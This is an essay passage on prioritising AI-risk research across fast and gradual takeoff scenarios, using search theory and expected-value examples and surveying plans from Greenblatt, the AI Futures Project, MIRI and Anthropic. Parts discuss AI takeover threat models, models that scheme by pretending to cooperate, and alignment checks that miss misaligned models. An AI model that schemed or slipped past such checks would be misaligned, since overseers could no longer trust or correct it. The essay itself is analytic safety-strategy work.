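In the original joke, the man knows he is looking in the wrong place. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) distinguishes this from a case where he doesn't know where he lost the item. He can then sensibly start under the lamp, as long as he is prepared to search the dark alley later. People who work on AI risk are in this second position, because nobody knows what kind of takeoff will happen.

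Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost objects, can show when to move on. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the keys are in the dark and a 20% chance that they are under the lamp, and that searching in the dark is ten times slower. Let one unit of effort be enough to find the keys about 63% of the time if they are under the lamp. After $a$ units there, the chance of having missed them is $e^{-a}$. After $b$ units in the dark, it is $e^{-0.1b}$. The rate at which further searching adds to the chance of success is then

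$$\text{under the lamp: } 0.2\,e^{-a} \qquad\qquad \text{in the dark: } 0.8 \times 0.1\,e^{-0.1b}$$

At the start, these rates are 0.2 under the lamp and 0.08 in the dark, so the drunk should begin under the lamp even though the keys are probably somewhere else. The rate under the lamp falls as he searches there, and the two become equal when $e^{-a} = 0.4$, after $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92, units of effort. If he hasn't found the keys by then, the chance that they are in the dark has risen from 80% to about 91%. From then on, he should keep the two rates equal by putting in ten units of effort in the dark for each unit under the lamp.

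| Total effort | Lamp only | Dark only | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| 3 units | 19% | 21% | 27% |
| 10 units | 20% | 51% | 61% |

The drunk's mistake is therefore to stay under the lamp. If he has only one unit of effort, searching the dark as well barely improves his chance of success. But if he has ten, never leaving the lamp reduces that chance by two thirds.

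The searcher should instead start in the dark if searching there is less than four times slower, or if he is more than about 91% sure that the keys are there.

Rescue services use the same method. Such a search plan is "uniformly optimal", meaning it maximises the searcher's estimated chance of success no matter when the search has to stop. According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), these plans are the theoretical basis of the US Coast Guard's planning system for search and rescue. But the estimate is subjective and can be wrong. If the drunk wrongly thinks that the dark and the lamp are equally likely places, he will stay under the lamp for 2.3 units instead of 0.92, while believing that he is following the best plan.

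The calculation carries over to AI risk if finding the keys means solving the safety problem of whichever future happens. In the example with a total risk of 22%, a fast takeoff accounts for about 68% of the danger. If work on it is ten times slower than work on gradual trajectories, people should begin with gradual trajectories and start dividing their effort between the two after about 1.5 units. The critics are therefore wrong to object to starting with tractable work, but their objection does apply to a field that has already done much of that work and still sends nearly all its newcomers to it.

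### Where the analogy fails

AI researchers often can't tell whether they have solved a safety problem, whereas someone looking for lost keys knows when they have found them. Researchers therefore have to decide when to turn to fast takeoff by estimating how much useful work remains, rather than waiting for a clear success or failure on gradual trajectories.

People can also change how likely a fast takeoff is, whereas the drunk can't change where his keys are. An agreement that slows automated research, for example, makes a slower takeoff, which is easier to prepare for, more likely. Such an agreement could be worth more than any amount of preparation, but someone who only chooses which of the two scenarios to prepare for would never consider it.

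The probabilities may also change during the search. Boats drift while rescuers look for them, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Theory of Search* treats the object's movement as a separate topic. Similarly, the likelihood of a fast takeoff changes as AI companies publish results and governments respond, so a division of effort that was right in 2023 may be wrong in 2026.

Most importantly, the drunk could fetch a torch. With ten units of effort, his best division of the search gives him a 61% chance of finding the keys. Suppose he can spend one unit fetching a torch that may double his speed in the dark. If it works, his chance rises to about 78%, and if it doesn't, his chance falls to about 58%. The trip is worth making if the torch has a better than 18% chance of working. The difficulty of a research problem also depends partly on the tools people have built, which the joke overlooks by treating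 the darkness as fixed. Researchers can spend some of their time on methods that make later work faster, such as better ways to measure what AI adds to research.

### What exploration is worth

All of these calculations depend on an estimate of tractability, which is often little better than a guess when few people have studied the problem. A low estimate may then be a reason to check the estimate before neglecting the problem.

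Suppose a group has 100 researcher-years to spend. A year of work on gradual trajectories produces one unit of benefit. Work on fast takeoff has a 90% chance of being worthless and a 10% chance of producing five units a year. On average that is half a unit a year, so a group that has to commit itself immediately should choose gradual trajectories and expect 100 units. But if five researcher-years are enough to find out whether the work on fast takeoff is worthless, the group can expect

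$$95 \times (0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1) = 133 \text{ units}$$

The group will probably end up working on gradual trajectories anyway, and will have lost five years. The gain comes from the one case in ten where it finds something much better to do. Even if the exploration gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the expected total is about 108 units. If the exploration is perfectly reliable but the chance that the work is worthwhile is only 1%, the total falls to about 99, just below the 100 from committing immediately.

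Exploration is therefore worthwhile when it takes few resources, when success would be far better than the alternative, and when the group would change its plans in response to the results. A group gains nothing from exploring if it would stay with gradual trajectories whatever it found, or continue with fast takeoff after any number of failures.

METR's speedrun experiment and the economists' condition for a self-sustaining loop are examples of this kind of exploration. A few people with modest budgets turned a vague worry into questions that others can investigate. That is a good reason to distrust earlier judgements that nobody could do anything useful, though the success so far has mostly been in measurement.

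A failed exploration may only mean that the researchers tried the wrong approach, so someone can always argue for one more attempt. A group can limit repeated attempts by deciding beforehand how much it will spend and which results would justify continuing. It can also reopen the question when circumstances change, for instance when a new generation of AI systems makes a previously impossible experiment feasible.

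### Planning only for convenient worlds

People may also be drawn to gradual trajectories because those are the futures in which their plans seem to work. Yudkowsky warned against this way of thinking in a 2022 essay that was partly an April Fools' joke but mostly serious. He thought humanity would very probably fail to solve alignment, and he advised people to aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the odds of survival, however low, while still facing the world as they believed it to be. He argued that people who find reality hopeless tend to assume that some unlikely thing will go right. They then assume away the next unwelcome fact too, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being the real one.

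The errors compound when a plan depends on several convenient assumptions. Suppose a plan works only if takeoff is gradual (70% likely), companies voluntarily adopt an expensive safety method (60%), tests expose deceptive systems (50%) and governments respond in time (50%). Each assumption is at least as likely as not, but if they are independent, all four hold only about 10% of the time. The true figure could be higher because the assumptions may well be correlated. For example, governments are more likely to respond in time if takeoff is gradual. The planner still has to estimate the combined probability, and people who make convenient assumptions one at a time rarely do.

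This objection is strong against a chain of assumptions but weaker against a single assumption that is probably true. In a discussion of the essay, one commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that people can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. Someone who thinks a gradual trajectory is 70% likely and directs their own research towards it is still reasoning about the real world, as long as they remember the other 30% when making decisions that affect it.

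Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He agreed that people need to face bad odds but found the talk of dying demotivating. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should plan for such a draw, even if it is unlikely, because playing safely will almost certainly lose.

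Ladish thought people might have to spend most of their time looking for "outs", or possible ways to avoid catastrophe, and he did not want them to rely entirely on one unlikely hope. He distinguished improbable assumptions that are comfortable to make from those that must hold for people to survive at all. For example, if avoiding a catastrophe requires both a safety method and an agreement to use it, a researcher can reasonably work on the method as if the agreement will exist, because the method is useless otherwise.

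A gradual takeoff is a requirement of this kind only if a fast one is certain to be fatal. In the earlier example, people survive half of all fast takeoffs, so the chance of a fast takeoff that they survive is 15%, and their total chance of survival is 78%. About a fifth of the futures in which people survive therefore contain a fast takeoff, and someone who plans only for gradual takeoffs ignores those futures.

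The convenient plan would not be justified even if a fast takeoff were certain to be fatal. Research on surviving one would then be pointless, but each point of probability moved to a gradual trajectory would reduce total risk by 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 in the original example. A planner can safely leave out a fast takeoff only if nothing they might do would affect its likelihood or its consequences. That is a much stronger claim than low tractability, and anyone who works at an AI company or advises a government would find it very hard to defend.

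Several commenters thought Ladish's advice was risky. People dealing with AI can't work out all their outs, as card players often can, so someone who pursues the few they can think of may destroy others they haven't noticed. For example, a hostile campaign against an AI company might slow it for a few months but ruin the trust needed for a lasting agreement. One commenter added that a hundred people each playing to their own outs would often undermine each other's efforts. Another pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but thought it a bigger problem that too few people were trying to make good plans.

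These objections apply most to drastic attempts to prevent a fast takeoff. They hardly apply to a small research project on how fast takeoff might be, which at worst wastes a few years. A group that feels hopeless about technical research should be especially careful if it tries to make a fast takeoff less likely instead, because a failed attempt can leave everyone worse off.

Yudkowsky measured progress in log odds, which make improvements from a very low starting point easier to see. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. The scale may help people stay motivated, and it does no harm when they apply it to humanity's overall chance of survival, but it would mislead them if they applied it to each scenario separately. Going from 1% to 2% in a fast takeoff would look better than going from 80% to 85% in a gradual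 one, although the second improvement would raise the overall chance of survival five times as much if the two scenarios were equally likely.

Gradual scenarios may be less tractable than they look. *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe that could unfold without everyone ever agreeing that things have gone wrong. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes a very smooth takeoff and a moderate chance that superintelligent AI is somewhat nice. It still guesses that, unless people fully solve alignment early on and build extremely robust safeguards, most biological humans will die, die out or leave their humanity behind within about 10 to 80 years. Some of those outcomes are worse than others. But anyone who prioritises gradual scenarios because they look manageable also has to plan for the decades after takeoff, and keeping humans safe alongside far more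 capable AI systems for that long may be no more tractable than preparing for a fast takeoff.

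## How researchers and organisations divide their effort

Organisations that work on AI risk choose which scenario to prioritise every time they hire someone, and few simply pick the one in which research is easiest. Several first consider how much governments and companies will be willing to do about the risk, because that largely determines how much time safety researchers will have.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

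*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders possible futures by political will, from strong international cooperation down to almost no effort.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years |
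| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computation | Whatever the team can fit in while the company races |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none, so the main task is to raise political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

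Plan A would probably rank first on tractability alone, because it offers ten years, ample resources and a gradual trajectory, but it has little risk left to remove and may be unlikely. Suppose it has a 5% chance of happening. Research that eliminated its entire 7% risk would then lower the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points. If Plan D has a 40% chance, lowering its risk by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by 0.4 points. Plan E has the most risk to remove, but a safety method does little good if nobody is willing to use it.

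The same estimates could also support the case for political work. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points, as much as making Plan D 1.7 points safer in the example. The advice to concentrate on Plans C and D therefore depends partly on the tractability of creating political will, which is separate from the tractability of the research.

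### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

In 2026, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen drafted an alignment roadmap for a Plan C world. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover. Even then, they think a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals is arguably the most likely outcome. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and expect real companies to behave less reasonably.

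A company with so short a lead must decide when to use it. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally keep going until AI systems are capable enough to take over safety research and strategy, then pause to make sure the systems can be trusted with both. They would wait until then because more capable systems do more safety research per month. In one estimate, they assume that if AI multiplies the labour going into AI research by $x$, it multiplies the labour going into safety research by about $x^{0.6}$. A six-month pause would then produce about one year's worth of safety research when $x$ is 3, and about two and a half years' worth when $x$ is 15.

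Waiting also means working with more capable systems that may be scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing their own goals). Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of this risk in exchange for more productive research later.

Some researchers give tractability a good deal of weight when they choose research methods. They want experiments that quickly give informative results, such as having one team attack a company's safeguards while another improves them. If a method fails, a company can give up the objective it served or switch to techniques it has independent reasons to trust, such as keeping an AI's reasoning readable.

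However, they do not simply favour whatever is easiest to study. Researchers can learn about scheming by training models to imitate it, by studying models that have started scheming more or less by themselves, or by studying other behaviour with a similar structure. The first approach does not require catching a real schemer, but its results may not carry over to real scheming. They therefore guess, with low confidence, that trained imitations provide only a sixth of the expected value of this research, compared with half from models that scheme by themselves and a third from structural comparisons. They expect to shift effort later towards whichever approach looks most promising.

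The roadmap also sets aside effort in every phase for buying time. For example, AI systems could help develop ways to verify an international agreement. If the company caught a model scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen would use the evidence to push for Plan A.

### Trying to reach a slower world

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to monitor nearly all AI chips and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that the agreement would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research.

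Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path does not allow enough. He therefore wants to make the trajectory more gradual, which is different from the tractability argument that researchers should prepare for a gradual trajectory.

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum lists Greenblatt among the six authors. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help. This is compatible with his earlier advice, because a field that works mainly on Plans C and D can still put some people on Plan A.

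Such a plan may also be worth preparing before anyone wants it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, cites Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop, so a government that started during the crisis might be too late. If there is a 10% chance of a crisis that makes governments willing to act, and having a plan ready raises the chance of a good agreement in that crisis from 20% to 30%, then preparing the plan makes a good agreement one percentage point more likely overall, even though an agreement is impossible today.

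MIRI's Technical Governance Team goes further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the US government races for global control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
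| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team puts its main effort into the first scenario, though it acknowledges that this would be difficult to implement and that a halt might have to last for decades. Light-Touch is the easiest to implement because it resembles the present, but the team considers it extremely unsafe. Tractability therefore has little influence on which future the team aims for.

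Tractability has more influence on the first step. Governments may not agree to halt AI development now, but they could agree that they should be able to halt it later. Researchers can already study what this would take, including which chips governments would have to monitor and how a company should respond to an emergency. The agenda lists about 400 research questions. Some concern the other three scenarios, including how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. If governments never become willing to halt, the work on a halt may achieve little, but some of the answers would still be useful as AI development continues.

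MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people who work on alignment with AI systems to converge on wrong answers. He still sees some hope that the attempt would persuade governments to shut development down completely. Alexander worries that a long halt would collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. He also expects a country that cheats to be able to hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could eventually give it a decisive lead. Each side is trying to avoid relying on the step it finds least tractable: solving alignment within a decade or so for Soares, and keeping an agreement in force much longer than that for Alexander. In an online discussion of Plan A, one of its authors conceded that a complete shutdown might be the better plan.

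Plans can also leave out something necessary because it looks hard. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* criticises plans that dismiss international governance as impractical, since it may prove essential. Its own plan is for a single responsible developer, so it does not assume there will be a treaty. A developer can reasonably leave diplomacy to others, as long as it does not treat diplomacy as worthless.

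### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) divides scenarios by how hard it would be to make AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing training methods would largely be enough. In the intermediate case, catastrophe would be plausible, but extensive research could prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody could reliably control a system much more capable than people, so Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and help stop anyone from building one.

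Anthropic did not claim to know which case was true. Safety research makes the most difference in the intermediate case, because the optimistic case hardly needs it and no amount would be enough in the pessimistic one. But Anthropic did not propose to ignore the pessimistic case. If alignment proved intractable, the company would have to work on something else.

A later proposal, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, describes how a company might find out how tractable alignment is. Researchers would train a model and use many methods at once to check it for signs of bad goals. If they found any, they would look for the approximate cause, undo as much of the later training as necessary and try again. The hypothesis is that a fairly small number of attempts will probably produce a model with no warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says the approach has already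 motivated major parts of its safety research. It also says that if the attempts kept failing in the same ways, the researchers would change plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem tractable.

A company that repeatedly failed to produce a model that passed its alignment checks would learn something about how hard alignment is, but it might not learn much from succeeding. Suppose the checks miss 40% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has a 71% chance of being aligned, and researchers need 1.4 attempts on average to get a pass. If only a tenth of attempts produce an aligned model, that chance falls to 22%, but researchers still need only 2.2 attempts on average. The company could therefore finish quickly in either case and wrongly conclude that the problem was easy. Better checks would help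 it tell the two cases apart, so they are worth working on even for someone unsure whether alignment is tractable.

Anthropic's public position has also moved towards slowing down. In 2023, it linked a halt to evidence that safety was extremely hard to achieve. By 2026, it was calling for a way to slow or pause development, though it was still building new models and researching how to align them. The company now seems to consider how fast AI is improving as well as how hard alignment is.

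### Why a field should spread out when one person need not

These plans can look like rivals, but a field with hundreds of researchers can pursue several at once. One reason is diminishing returns. By the rule for weighing scenarios, one more unit of effort on scenario $i$ is worth $p_i V_i k_i / R_i$, which falls as the total effort $R_i$ rises. A field uses its effort best when this value is the same for every scenario, because otherwise it could gain by moving someone. This requires

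$$R_i \propto p_i V_i k_i$$

The best share of effort for a scenario is proportional to its probability, stakes and tractability. A fast takeoff should get about 240 out of 10,000 researcher-years with the break-even ratio of 40 from the original worked example, or about 970 with the revised ratio of about 9. Low tractability reduces a scenario's share but does not eliminate it unless extra effort would achieve nothing.

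If a fast takeoff is on course to receive 100 researcher-years when it should receive 240, a researcher does the most good by working on it full time rather than dividing her own week in these proportions. Once it is on course for 240, the next person should work on another scenario. The totals include future work, so the right share of today's researchers to put on a fast takeoff may be larger than these figures suggest.

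Differences in skill are another reason to spread out. An engineer might produce ten units of benefit a year by testing AI systems or two by designing a treaty, while a lawyer might produce one from testing or five from treaty work. Together they would produce 11 units if both worked on testing because it looks more tractable on average, but 15 if each did the work they are better at. Forethought's different advice to workers and funders follows the same principle.

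The third reason is that an estimate of tractability may be wrong. Suppose each estimate has a 30% chance of picking the wrong scenario. If ten groups rely on the same estimate, there is a 30% chance that none of them works on the right one. If each group makes an independent estimate, that chance falls to about 6 in a million, but about three of the ten groups will usually be working on the wrong scenario.

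In practice, estimates are far from independent. Greenblatt wrote the framework of Plans A to E and helped write both *AI 2040* and the roadmap for Plan C, so agreement among the three is weak evidence that any of them is right. MIRI's disagreement is useful to the field partly because its researchers start from different assumptions. A funder that supported only groups that shared its estimates would lose this protection against shared errors, however carefully it had made those estimates.

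### Covering every opening

*Every point of intervention* (2025) argues for spreading effort very widely. Suppose a disaster happens only if five events all occur, each with a probability of 90%. The chance of disaster is then $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If people make each event ten percentage points less likely, the chance falls to $0.8^5$, or about 33%. To get the same result by working on only one event, they would have to reduce its probability from 90% to 50%.

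Making five events slightly less likely may well be easier than making one event much less likely. An event can often come about in several ways, some of them easy to prevent. For example, several funders might be willing to support a dangerous project, and it may be easy to dissuade two of them but almost impossible to dissuade the rest. People who keep working on the same event will soon run out of easy steps, while easy steps against the other four may still be available.

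The essay gives the example of someone trying almost alone to interest the French government in the risk of extinction from AI. The essay's author thought this effort fairly valuable without knowing how tractable it was, although policy experts tend to regard only the United States and China as important. A commenter suggested that neglectedness is much easier to judge than tractability, so finding that nobody works on a problem should at least prompt people to assess it properly.

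The author also thinks organisations tend to overrate their own specialities. Each has to concentrate on one or two things, so it must reject many options that others in the field should still pursue. If everyone treats those rejections as advice for the whole field, nobody takes up the neglected work. A newcomer can gain an advantage by studying a neglected approach seriously, even with no special talent for it at first.

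*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* applies similar reasoning to the design of a single plan. The essay criticises Google's safety plan for depending on eight conditions, since the failure of any one could ruin it, and recommends building in alternatives. A plan that needs all of three independent conditions, each with an even chance of holding, works 12.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% if any one of them is enough.

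However, covering every opening has drawbacks. *Every point of intervention* compares the strategy to a full-court press in basketball, in which defenders challenge the other team everywhere on the court. The press tires the defenders and leaves fewer of them near their own basket. A small field may not have enough people to cover every opening. If a project needs five people to achieve anything, a field of 30 people spread over 15 projects will achieve nothing, while a field of 500 could support a hundred projects. Experienced supervisors are even scarcer, so a large field may also have to leave some openings uncovered.

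The arithmetic also holds only if stopping any one event is enough to prevent disaster. If each of the five could cause a disaster by itself, partial success against one would leave the other four in place. People would then still have to work on all five, but weak efforts on each may not reduce the risk much.

Some efforts may also do harm. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends four kinds of work instead of one detailed plan: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful, careful AI projects. Many people concerned about AI risk think such projects make things worse, presumably because a careful company that succeeds can also intensify the race to develop AI. Including these projects makes the field broader, but their critics would rather nobody worked on them.

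A field therefore needs a way to drop projects as well as start them. Short trials with a stopping rule cost much less than a permanent organisation for every approach, and a funder can ask people outside the team whether an approach could backfire.
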